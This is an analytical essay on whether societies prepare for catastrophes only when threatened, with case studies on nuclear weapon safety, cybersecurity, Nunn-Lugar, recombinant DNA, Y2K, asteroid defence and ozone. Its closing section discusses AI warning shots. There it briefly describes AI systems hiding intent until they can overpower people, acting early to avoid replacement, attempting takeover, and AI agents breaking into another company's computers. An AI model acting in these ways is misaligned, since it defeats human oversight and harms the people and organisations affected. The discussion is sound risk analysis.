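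For much of the 1960s, the United States kept bombers in the air with live hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961, one of these planes broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. One went through most of the steps that lead to detonation as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, later wrote that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Bombers also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Both times, the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

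Sandia's engineers found that fire could defeat the older safety switches, because burnt circuit boards can conduct electricity along unintended paths. By the early 1970s they had designed a better system. A "strong link" blocks current from the detonators until it receives a distinctive signal that fire or lightning is very unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to work that fails early in a fire, so the weapon is disabled before heat can damage the strong link. The goal was to keep the chance of an accident causing a nuclear explosion below one in a million.

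The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of at least one explosion would have been about 27 per cent (1 − 0.99³²). Under a standard of one in a million per accident, it would have been about 0.003 per cent.

The first bomb with the new system entered service in 1977, but older weapons were harder to deal with. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president at Sandia, had written to the government's atomic energy officials to urge that the armed services refit the bombs carried by aircraft on alert, or restrict their use until they did. The services were slow to agree because, according to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), commanders preferred to spend money on new weapons, and removing bombs for repair would have left fewer ready to use against the Soviet Union.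 In 1980 a technician dropped a socket in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and it punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead, which lacked the new system, out of the silo.

Coded locks stop people from using a nuclear weapon without permission. Around 1960, American visitors to NATO bases found nuclear bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered locks for weapons in Europe in 1962, before any thief or rebellious officer had seized one. The Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its own weapons because it feared that missing codes would prevent a launch. Officials acted quickly on the possibility of misuse, which supports the prediction claim a little, but fear of a Soviet attack still created resistance to locks where readiness seemed most urgent.

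Accidents and the ordinary replacement of old weapons helped eventually bring the safer designs into use. The accidents gave the engineers evidence, and the one at Thule ended routine flights with live bombs. In 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories warned Congress about a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert. Newspapers reported the danger, and the defence secretary had the missile removed from those aircraft. Later that year, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported that roughly half the American stockpile still lacked the modern system. President Bush took all bombers off alert in September 1991 and retired thousands of older weapons. The engineers had argued for most of these changes since the early 1970s, but the government made the largest ones only when the enemy was disappearing.

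Someone who believes that nuclear deterrence prevented a third world war can accept all of this and still think the readiness was worth the danger. Even so, the accidents show that a government can fail for years to take an easy step to reduce risk because of the enemy it is preparing to fight.

### Organisations under constant attack

Hacking suggests that having an enemy is not enough to make organisations prepare. It is a better test than terrorism because hackers attack all the time, yet some large companies have still lacked basic protection. In 2017 hackers took personal data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through a flaw for which a fix had been available for two months. In 2021 criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American east coast, through an account that did not require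 a second proof of identity.

Cases like these come from organisations that hackers defeated, so they can't show what is typical. Nor does a successful attack prove that a company spent too little, since perfect protection would cost more than it saves. Two economists, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, set out the calculation in 2002. A company that spends an amount *z* on security gains

net benefit = (*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*

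Here *v* is the chance of a successful attack without the spending, *S*(*z*) is the chance after spending *z*, and *L* is the company's loss from an attack. For two broad families of *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss *v* × *L*. The first measures remove most of the risk, and later ones remove less and less.

Suppose a hospital faces a 10 per cent yearly chance of an attack that would cost it $10 million. Its expected loss is $1 million, so it should spend at most about $370,000 on protection. But the attack would also cost patients and neighbouring hospitals $20 million, and counting their losses raises the limit to about $1.1 million. Even though the hospital knows it has an enemy and estimates the odds correctly, it may still spend only a third of what would be best for everyone. Having an enemy therefore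 does not solve the problem of shared losses described in the models of under-preparation.

Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at RAND, studied about 12,000 cyber incidents and estimated in 2016 that a typical one cost the company less than $200,000. That was around 0.4 per cent of its yearly revenue and about as much as it spent each year on computer security. On those figures, many companies had little reason of their own to spend more on security. The estimate doesn't reflect the rare incidents that cost far more, and it leaves out most of the harm to customers.

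Armed forces exist to face enemies and would bear the harm themselves, so shared losses can't be the main reason they prepare poorly. According to Brookings, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said in 2017 that almost no major American weapons system had computer systems that anyone could confidently vouch for. The Pentagon's own testers often used fairly simple tools to take control of weapons. This is probably partly because a general can see that a missile flies, but not that its software is secure. The officers who manage new weapons also answer mainly for cost, schedule and performance.

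The attack on Colonial Pipeline led the company to shut the line for several days, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. Until then federal security guidelines for pipelines had been voluntary. Within three weeks the government ordered operators to report attacks, and in July it required specific protections. Hackers had threatened pipelines for years, but the presence of an adversary did not produce binding rules until an attack visibly disrupted ordinary life.

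### Paying a former enemy to disarm

In 1991 the Soviet Union was falling apart with around 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. An attempted coup that August raised doubts about who controlled them, and American specialists began to worry more about theft, unpaid guards and new nuclear states than about a planned attack. If a country needs an enemy before it will pay for its safety, Congress should have been reluctant to fund work on these risks.

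Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and Senator Sam Nunn first proposed using $1 billion of the defence budget to help the Soviet Union, but had to withdraw the plan in November when colleagues refused to send money to Moscow during a recession. Nunn, a Democrat, then joined Richard Lugar, a Republican, to promote a narrower bill for destroying and securing weapons. They invited senators to briefings where specialists explained what might happen to the warheads. The Senate approved the bill by 86 votes to 8 within weeks, and President Bush signed it in December, shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved. The law allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million, about 0.14 per cent of that year's defence budget.

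The programme, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, paid to dismantle missiles, bombers and submarines and to better protect warheads and materials. Over two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. Arms treaties would have required some of this destruction anyway, but the new governments had little money, and American payments made the work faster and safer. Critics objected that the aid let Russia spend its own money on new weapons.

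Few preparedness programmes seem to have achieved as much for as little money, and the programme did it by cooperating with the former enemy. This is evidence against the idea that a country invests in preparedness only while a hostile state is threatening it. It is weaker evidence against the need for a salient threat, because Soviet warheads were still a salient threat. People around the world had watched the coup on television, they had feared the warheads for forty years, and the programme's supporters warned that terrorists might buy one.

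Support was also weak at first. The Pentagon had to take the early money from its other programmes, and it spent slowly. The programme later extended to biological dangers, including work with former weapons scientists. Sell and Watson report that the Pentagon's funding for cooperative biological work rose from $169 million in 2010 to a proposed $306 million for 2014. In Russia, the programme had made both countries safer, but it ended as relations grew worse. The Russian government declined to renew the original agreement, which expired in 2013, and after annexing Crimea it stopped most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security.

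### Why rivals neglect dangers to everyone

In a dissertation he defended at the University of Toronto in 2022, the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that powerful states seldom treat dangers to all humanity as matters of security because they fear each other more than they fear those dangers (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

Sears used securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority persuades an audience that it threatens their survival and justifies extraordinary measures. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner*, which applies his work to AI, illustrates how little this depends on the number of deaths. If smoke from a power station near a border killed ten people a year in the neighbouring country, nobody would expect that country to bomb the station, but if a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site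 would seem a real possibility.

"Macrosecuritisation" applies the same process to a group larger than a nation, up to all of humanity. Sears defined it as failing when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on a danger presents it as a threat to humanity and offers a way to survive it, but states do not respond well enough to remove or reduce it. He argued that two accounts of security compete at such moments. In one, the danger threatens everyone and calls for restraint by all, while in the other, the danger is what a rival will do with the technology and the remedy is to stay ahead.

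According to the abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears studied in detail the attempts at international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014, a case that now depends largely on the United States and China. He examined whether the account that prevailed depended on how stable the balance of power was, how strong the domestic groups promoting each account were, and what political leaders believed about the threat.

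In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to oversee dangerous nuclear activities, but would give up its own bombs only once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each feared that the other would gain an advantage in the meantime, and an arms race followed. A lack of warning does not explain their failure to agree, since many of the scientists who had built the bomb had described it as a danger to civilisation.

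*Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases from Sears's wider record. Efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons at least partly succeeded. The efforts that failed concerned international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI. Sears found that in these cases the great powers never agreed that the danger to humanity took priority.

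Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, questioned some of these verdicts. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, so the treaty may not have made anyone safer. Belfield also suggested that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, was an excellent example of agreement between great powers. The two superpowers signed it in 1972, while still aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

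The ten cases are also not independent tests, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. And an international agreement requires the great powers to agree, so finding a consensus behind each success is partly a matter of definition. A stronger test would measure how hostile the powers were before negotiations began. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, suggests that hostility does not always prevent success. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, so each could serve its own security and humanity's at the same time.

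Later writers have proposed other obstacles. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that earlier studies do not convincingly explain the failures on nuclear weapons and climate change. They base their own explanation on how warnings of extinction treat humanity's time as possibly finite. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear deterrence gives states a sense of identity and routine they are reluctant to lose. Either obstacle could persist after a rivalry eased.

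*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but gives more weight to timing. When the bomb was new, leaders disagreed about whether it threatened humanity, and by the time they agreed, governments had organised their defence around it. Deterrence also seems to make major wars rarer, but if it fails, the resulting war would be far worse. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, points out that people alive today get most of the benefit, while other countries and later generations bear most of the expected harm.

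The same summary cites surveys, from the Cold War and more recently, in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them but did not name it among their country's biggest problems, even though they faced an enemy with thousands of warheads. Nuclear war seemed far off, and they felt unable to do anything about it, whereas unemployment and inflation were already affecting them.

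## Programmes that began without an enemy or a disaster

One lasting programme that began without an enemy or a vivid danger would refute the claim that societies need a salient threat to prepare for catastrophic risks. The four best-known candidates are the safety rules for recombinant DNA research, the repair of computers before the year 2000, the search for dangerous asteroids, and the protection of the ozone layer. How well each one works as a counterexample depends on whether an enemy or a vivid danger preceded it.

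| Programme | First warning | First serious money or rule | Vivid event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1971, among researchers | Moratorium in July 1974, federal guidelines in June 1976 | None involving recombinant DNA |
| Year 2000 computer problem | 1971, in print | Repairs at one US agency from 1989, large budgets from about 1996 | None before the deadline |
| Asteroid defence | 1970s | About $4 million a year from 1998, $20 million from 2012 | Comet impact on Jupiter in 1994, Chelyabinsk meteor in 2013 |
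| Ozone layer | June 1974 | US ban on most CFC aerosols in 1978, treaties in 1985 and 1987 | Ozone-hole paper in May 1985 |

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to join genes from different organisms, and scientists at a conference that June asked its two chairs to write to the National Academy of Sciences about the hazards.

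The academy turned to Berg, whose committee met in April 1974. The committee recommended a pause in the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and an international conference, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. Berg's group published its request for a pause in *Science* on 26 July, asking colleagues not to give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and not to insert genes from tumour viruses into them. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

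In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments on an open bench, while riskier ones required sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. The NIH based its guidelines of June 1976 on this scheme, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. The guidelines bound only researchers at institutions with NIH money, but most American biologists depended on that money and could lose it by breaking the rules. The guidelines still apply in revised form.

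When scientists announced their moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, there had been no known accident with the technology and nobody had an enemy in mind. Most of the public first heard of the danger from that announcement. Pollack had raised his objection two years before the 1973 smallpox leak from a London laboratory, which killed two people and which a defender of the necessity claim could cite as the salient threat. The case is a clear counterexample if the test is whether a danger held public or official attention before specialists proposed something.

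The scientists at Asilomar did have reason to fear outside regulation and lawsuits. Berg warned them that outsiders would impose rules if their own looked self-serving. On the last evening, lawyers told the participants that they and their universities could face very large claims if a laboratory worker fell ill. The meeting was "contentious and grueling", according to The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, and many participants who had resisted strict rules accepted them the next morning.

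Fear of regulation and lawsuits therefore probably helped to produce the agreement at Asilomar, and a similar fear may have motivated AI companies' early safety policies. It explains the moratorium less well, because no legislature was considering rules for gene splicing in July 1974, and the scientists made regulation more likely by publicising the hazard. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of the riskier research at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and Congress debated more than a dozen bills the following year but passed none. Fear of regulation also doesn't support the necessity claim, which is about the danger that a programme guards against. If a threat to researchers' independence also counted, then any incentive would, and the claim would no longer be about catastrophes.

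The pause also required little sacrifice. It lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and disrupted no established business. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how an early cloning experiment had encouraged both safety concerns and commercial hopes, which were already in tension. But Genentech, the first company to build a business on the technique, was not founded until April 1976. Researchers with shareholders and products on sale might have found it harder to stop.

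The diseases that Berg and his colleagues feared did not appear, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978. The precautions may have prevented nothing, but they still count against the claim that societies need a salient threat to prepare, because that claim is about what moves people to prepare, not whether they judged the danger correctly.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. In 1999 such a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 0 and get minus 65. Depending on the program, the computer might stop, reject the person's pension claim, or calculate a century of interest on a loan.

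Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned in print about the year 2000 computer problem in 1971 and again in 1979, with little effect. The US Social Security Administration started repairs after a program that scheduled repayments into the next century failed in 1989. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published an article called "Doomsday 2000" in the trade newspaper *Computerworld*, and large companies began to set aside money over the next few years. President Clinton did not appoint a council to coordinate the work until February 1998.

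The Department of Commerce estimated in 1999 that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem between 1995 and 2001. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. Federal agencies accounted for a little over $8 billion of the American total, up from their first estimate of $2.3 billion. Companies, states and cities paid for the rest because they owned the computers. A bank that failed to repair its systems would have lost customers, and so would have borne much of the loss itself. In terms of the earlier model, the country did not have to pay for a benefit that went mostly to foreigners.

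Three other features made the problem unusually easy to act on. The deadline of 1 January 2000 was fixed, so a manager who put off the repairs was likely to face the consequences himself rather than leave them to a successor. Engineers could also test for the fault by setting the clock forward on a copy of a system, which is much easier than finding out whether a country is ready for a pandemic. Finally, some faults appeared early. In 1997, a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of his cash registers because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000.

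That case was also an early sign of the liability that worried directors. Shareholders could sue them for ignoring a known danger, and customers could sue over products that stopped working. The Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to disclose how ready they were, and bank regulators inspected every bank. But a company that shared what it knew about a faulty product might help someone sue it, so Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect such disclosures and another in 1999 to limit lawsuits.

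Few serious failures followed. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield gave about 150 pregnant women wrong results from a Down's syndrome test, and the United States lost the use of some spy-satellite data for a few days. People have argued ever since about whether there were so few failures because the repairs worked or because the danger was small.

Critics point out that Italy, Russia and many small firms did far less and also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that many organisations would have done better to wait and repair whatever broke. Defenders reply that countries that started late depended less on old, interconnected systems and benefited from corrected software that American and British customers had already paid for.

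Both sides may be right about different computers. Suppose checking a small firm's system costs $10,000, and one system in twenty would fail and cost its owner $50,000. Checking twenty of them costs $200,000 and prevents $50,000 of damage, so the owners should wait. But if a failure at a large bank would cost $50 million, checking its system is worthwhile even when the chance of a fault is one in a thousand. The experience of the countries that did little suggests that much of the last money spent achieved nothing. It is weaker evidence about the first repairs at banks and pension agencies, where tests had found real faults.

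Managers also had reason to spend too much. A manager whowrongly refused to pay for checks would be exposed on a known date, while one who paid for useless checks could say that they had worked. This resembles the equilibrium in Fishman and Klunover's model in which every leader acts, regardless of what the competent leaders know.

The repairs show that people can prepare on a huge scale without an enemy or a disaster. They are a weaker counterexample to the claim that preparation requires a salient threat. Specialists drew attention to the danger, but by the time most of the money was spent, the danger was in the news almost daily and some families were storing food and water. The programme also had an end date, so it never had to continue for decades after people lost interest.

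### Asteroid defence

According to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, astronomers began the first major search for near-Earth objects in 1973. These are asteroids and comets whose orbits pass close to Earth's. In 1990, a year after an asteroid passed unexpectedly close to Earth, Congress ordered a study of how to find the dangerous ones. NASA still had no lasting programme in July 1994, when fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, some up to two kilometres wide, struck Jupiter while astronomers around the world watched.

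The comet hurt nobody, but it showed that such collisions still happen. Scientific American's *Report says scientists lack funds to meet Congressional goal* counts it among the "wake-up calls", and campaigners were still citing it to Congress nine years after the collision, in *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003). NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast write in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that the agency set up the programme in the wake of the collision. Asteroid defence is therefore a poor counterexample to the necessity claim, because a vivid event, though hundreds of millions of miles away, came before the first steady funding. The collision could count as a focusing event under Birkland's definition because it revealed the possibility of future harm.

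Later events explain the budget's growth much less well. The table shows NASA's spending on asteroid defence, not adjusted for inflation. The figures for 2010 to 2019 come from Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), and those for 2024 and 2026 come from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | Events shortly before or during the year |
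|---|---|---|
| 1998–2009 | About 4 a year | Close approach of the asteroid Apophis predicted in 2004, survey law in 2005 |
| 2010 | 5.8 | White House proposes a fivefold increase for 2011 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Plan to move an asteroid near the Moon, Chelyabinsk meteor |
| 2017 | 60 | Congress starts to fund the DART spacecraft |
| 2019 | 157 | NASA builds DART |
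| 2024 | 296.7 | DART hits its target in 2022, NASA builds the NEO Surveyor telescope |
| 2026 | 304.2 (requested) | Asteroid 2024 YR4 makes the news in early 2025 |

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for the search. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in 2010 that about $4 million a year was not enough to find most of the dangerous objects, according to the National Space Society's *Defending Planet Earth*. NASA missed the deadline. By April 2025 it had found about 45 per cent, up from 24 per cent in September 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace it would reach 90 per cent in the late 2040s.

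Casey Dreier, who works on space policy at the Planetary Society, an advocacy group, says NASA's plans for astronauts led to the first large funding increases. The White House cancelled a return to the Moon in 2010 and proposed a visit to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to find a suitable one. The increase for 2014 accompanied a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. In both years NASA cited these plans when it asked for the money.

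On 15 February 2013 a meteor about 18 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. Dreier points out that the White House had already settled on $40 million for 2014, which counts against the meteor as the reason for the money. He suspects that local interests had much to do with the funding for DART, a spacecraft designed to knock an asteroid off course. Congress began paying for it before NASA formally requested the money, when the Maryland laboratory that would build it had no other planetary mission lined up. He infers this from the timing, but it is plausible.

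Chelyabinsk may have had more influence on NASA's organisation. In the agency's own history, *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg say that NASA's new responsibility for planetary defence in 2016 followed the explosion and reflected growing concern about impacts. The NASA Office of Inspector General gives an administrative reason: officials justified the new office by citing a 2014 audit that had found the existing work fragmented. The two accounts are compatible, since the auditors reported a year and a half after the meteor.

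In September 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft struck the small asteroid Dimorphos in a planned demonstration that threatened nobody, shortening the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. NASA had already decided to build NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids by their heat, so the impact can't explain that decision. Earlier versions of the telescope had lost out on funding to purely scientific missions. The project moved ahead after NASA gave planetary defence a separate budget. Even so, a shortage of funds delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the telescope's cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

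Those two spacecraft account for most of the growth. NEO Surveyor received $255.7 million of the programme's $296.7 million in 2024. The remaining $41.0 million paid for ground-based searches and related research. That was about what the whole programme received in 2014, but inflation had since reduced its value by roughly a quarter. In May 2025 the planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant.

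Early that year a real asteroid, 2024 YR4, caused concern. It was estimated to be 40 to 90 metres across, and in January the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1 per cent, which required NASA to notify other parts of the government and the United Nations. The odds for a new asteroid usually fall to zero within days, as The Space Review explains, but these kept rising for several weeks. By the end of February further observations had practically ruled out an impact.

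In May members of the House of Representatives held a hearing on asteroids while the White House was proposing to cut NASA's science budget by 47 per cent, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. The detailed request raised planetary defence funding slightly above the 2024 level. NASA was building the NEO Surveyor telescope and would have needed the money anyway, so the increase was not necessarily a response to the asteroid 2024 YR4. The request projected that planetary defence funding would fall to $81.0 million in 2028, once most of the telescope was paid for. It also proposed cancelling a spacecraft's visit to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in 2029.

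The White House requested about $3.9 billion for NASA science in 2026, but Congress approved $7.25 billion, a cut of only 1 per cent (The Planetary Society, *You just saved NASA's budget*). The White House proposed another deep cut to science for 2027 (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*), but a House committee proposed $283.7 million to keep NEO Surveyor on schedule (American Geophysical Union 2026). Engineers were still preparing it for launch in October 2026 (NASA 2026).

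Public support is less clear. The Pew Research Center found that six in ten Americans wanted NASA to make monitoring asteroids a top priority. In Friedman's survey, however, people ranked asteroid collisions 97th of 100 risks for federal spending. People seem to consider looking for asteroids a good use of a space agency, but not a high priority for federal spending.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, though nobody had yet measured any such loss. CFCs do not break down near the ground, so they drift upward. Molina and Rowland reasoned that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere would split off chlorine atoms, each of which could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead,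 more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause skin cancer.

Newspapers covered the story within months, and many Americans stopped buying aerosols that contained CFCs. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and the federal government banned most of these aerosols in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar rules. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, writes that the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years, until scientists discovered the ozone hole. That is broadly true of refrigerants and solvents, but it leaves out the aerosol bans, which were binding and based on a hypothesis.

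International talks were slower. The United Nations Environment Programme drew up a research plan in 1977, and governments began to negotiate a treaty in 1982. On 22 March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and the exchange of information but set no limits on CFCs. The United States and its allies had wanted other countries to adopt their ban on CFC aerosols, while the European Community preferred its own policy of capping production capacity. The governments agreed to keep working towards a binding protocol, with 1987 as their target.

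On 16 May 1985, 55 days after governments signed the Vienna Convention, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. Satellite images soon showed the loss over most of Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

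The aerosol bans, the Vienna Convention and the decision to seek binding limits all came before the ozone hole became public, and the limits came afterwards. Sources disagree about how much the hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol. The Option Space treats it as a warning shot that created the urgency for a treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators had set it aside because scientists did not yet know its cause. Politicians and voters at home may have been less careful about the cause, so the hole could have helped the treaty without being part of the talks.

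The ozone hole's influence is clearer after 1987. Measurements from flights over Antarctica in August and September that year had linked the ozone loss to chlorine, and in 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels. Without the hole, the treaty might have stayed weaker for much longer.

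The United States also had a strong selfish reason to sign. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, reports that by the same estimates the country would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had acted alone. These benefits are spread over more than a century and depend on uncertain forecasts, but they would exceed the cost even if the estimates were fifty times too high.

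Industry's resistance weakened too. The manufacturer DuPont had largely stopped looking for alternatives to CFCs around 1980, when it expected no further rules. It resumed the research in 1986, the year it began to support international limits. This contradicts The Option Space, which says that DuPont already had profitable alternatives when the ozone hole appeared. The prospect of regulation helped to produce the alternatives, which made regulation easier to accept.

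The early ozone rules show that governments can act without a disaster or an enemy. Public attention may still have been necessary, since the scientists' warning had alarmed many people about spray cans before officials wrote the bans.

### What took the place of a threat

A deadline helped with the year 2000 problem because the calendar fixed the date. Congress also required NASA to finish its asteroid survey by 2020, but nothing failed when that date passed, and nobody lost money or a job. Congress responded in 2022 by asking for annual reports. If a legislature wants a deadline to motivate preparation as a threat would, it has to attach money or a penalty to it.

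Being able to measure a hazard also helps, though less than one might expect. Engineers could count faulty programs, and chemists could calculate how much chlorine a tonne of CFCs would release. Astronomers can estimate what share of the large asteroids they have found, so auditors can show that NASA is behind, but NASA did not get enough money to catch up. Berg and his colleagues acted without any measurement of the danger. They could do so because they gave up little by pausing, and further research during the pause would show whether they had been too cautious.

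The cost of a precaution matters mostly relative to what the payer stands to lose. Deodorant manufacturers could switch to pumps or other propellants for very little. The year 2000 repairs were among the most expensive precautions ever taken in peacetime, yet companies paid for them because they would have suffered the failures themselves. The ozone rules took longest in refrigeration, where substitutes cost more and the harm fell on everyone.

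Liability can make someone bear a loss that would otherwise fall on others. It worried scientists at Asilomar and company directors facing the Y2K bug. It cannot help with asteroids, because nobody can be sued for an impact, and it works poorly for the largest accidents. A laboratory with $10 million in assets and insurance can lose no more in court over an escape that does $10 billion of damage than over one that does $10 million.

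In all four programmes a small group of experts raised the alarm, and the response depended on their authority. Berg's committee consisted of leading researchers in the field, and the NIH could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored its rules. Bemer had no such power in 1971. NASA's asteroid specialists had the backing of a law, but they competed for money in an agency whose scientists mostly wanted to explore planets. They did best when their work served other people's plans, such as an astronaut mission or a laboratory's next contract. Such plans can fund a programme for years but leave it vulnerable when they change. In 2017 NASA dropped the idea of towing an asteroid, but by then the search for asteroids had gained other supporters.

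These substitutes were often missing when other warnings failed. The engineers who calculated in 2008 that a large tsunami could reach the Fukushima plant could not say when it would come, had no cheap wall to offer, and had no power over the company's budget. The four programmes are famous partly because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often warnings without an enemy or a disaster lead to action. They do show that it sometimes happens, and the recombinant DNA guidelines are the clearest example.

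## Artificial intelligence: responses to incidents and rivalry, 2022-2026

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect governments to act only after a warning shot, an incident in which an AI system does limited harm or comes close to doing great harm. They hope one will happen and that voters and officials will then accept rules they now resist. Others in the movement think this hope is mistaken. The two sides argued mostly about hypothetical events until July 2026, when AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into another company's computers.

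### The debate over warning shots

Early writers on AI safety often expected no warning, because a system would have reason to behave well until it could overpower people. Some later writers think partial failures are more likely. Companies replace their models often, so a model might act too early rather than wait to be replaced. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one could attempt a takeover that it can't finish.

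Campaigners for a pause in AI development have objected to relying on warning shots. They consider it callous to hope for a disaster, and they doubt that people would understand one. If an AI system that runs hospital equipment killed several thousand patients in intensive care, for example, the news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers looked for explanations that protected their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. The campaigners conclude that people have to understand the danger beforehand, so a warning shot can't replace the slow work of persuading them.

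A related objection is that people can always disagree about what danger an event is evidence of. A warning shot does much less harm than the disaster it suggests is possible, so a sceptic can call it a bug that engineers have since fixed. Participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments were similarly reassured when their imaginary Mars rover survived a dust storm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any AI disaster people survive will probably come from a fairly weak system, so people may draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, companies could say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

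The other problem is that AI companies cannot learn from failures as engineers usually do. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. It changed the spacecraft, and six of its seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. An AI company trains its model rather than designing each part, so it has no equivalent part to inspect. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, companies respond by retraining the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. More hopeful people reply that real failures are valuable because engineers can study them in detail and cannot foresee them all in a laboratory.

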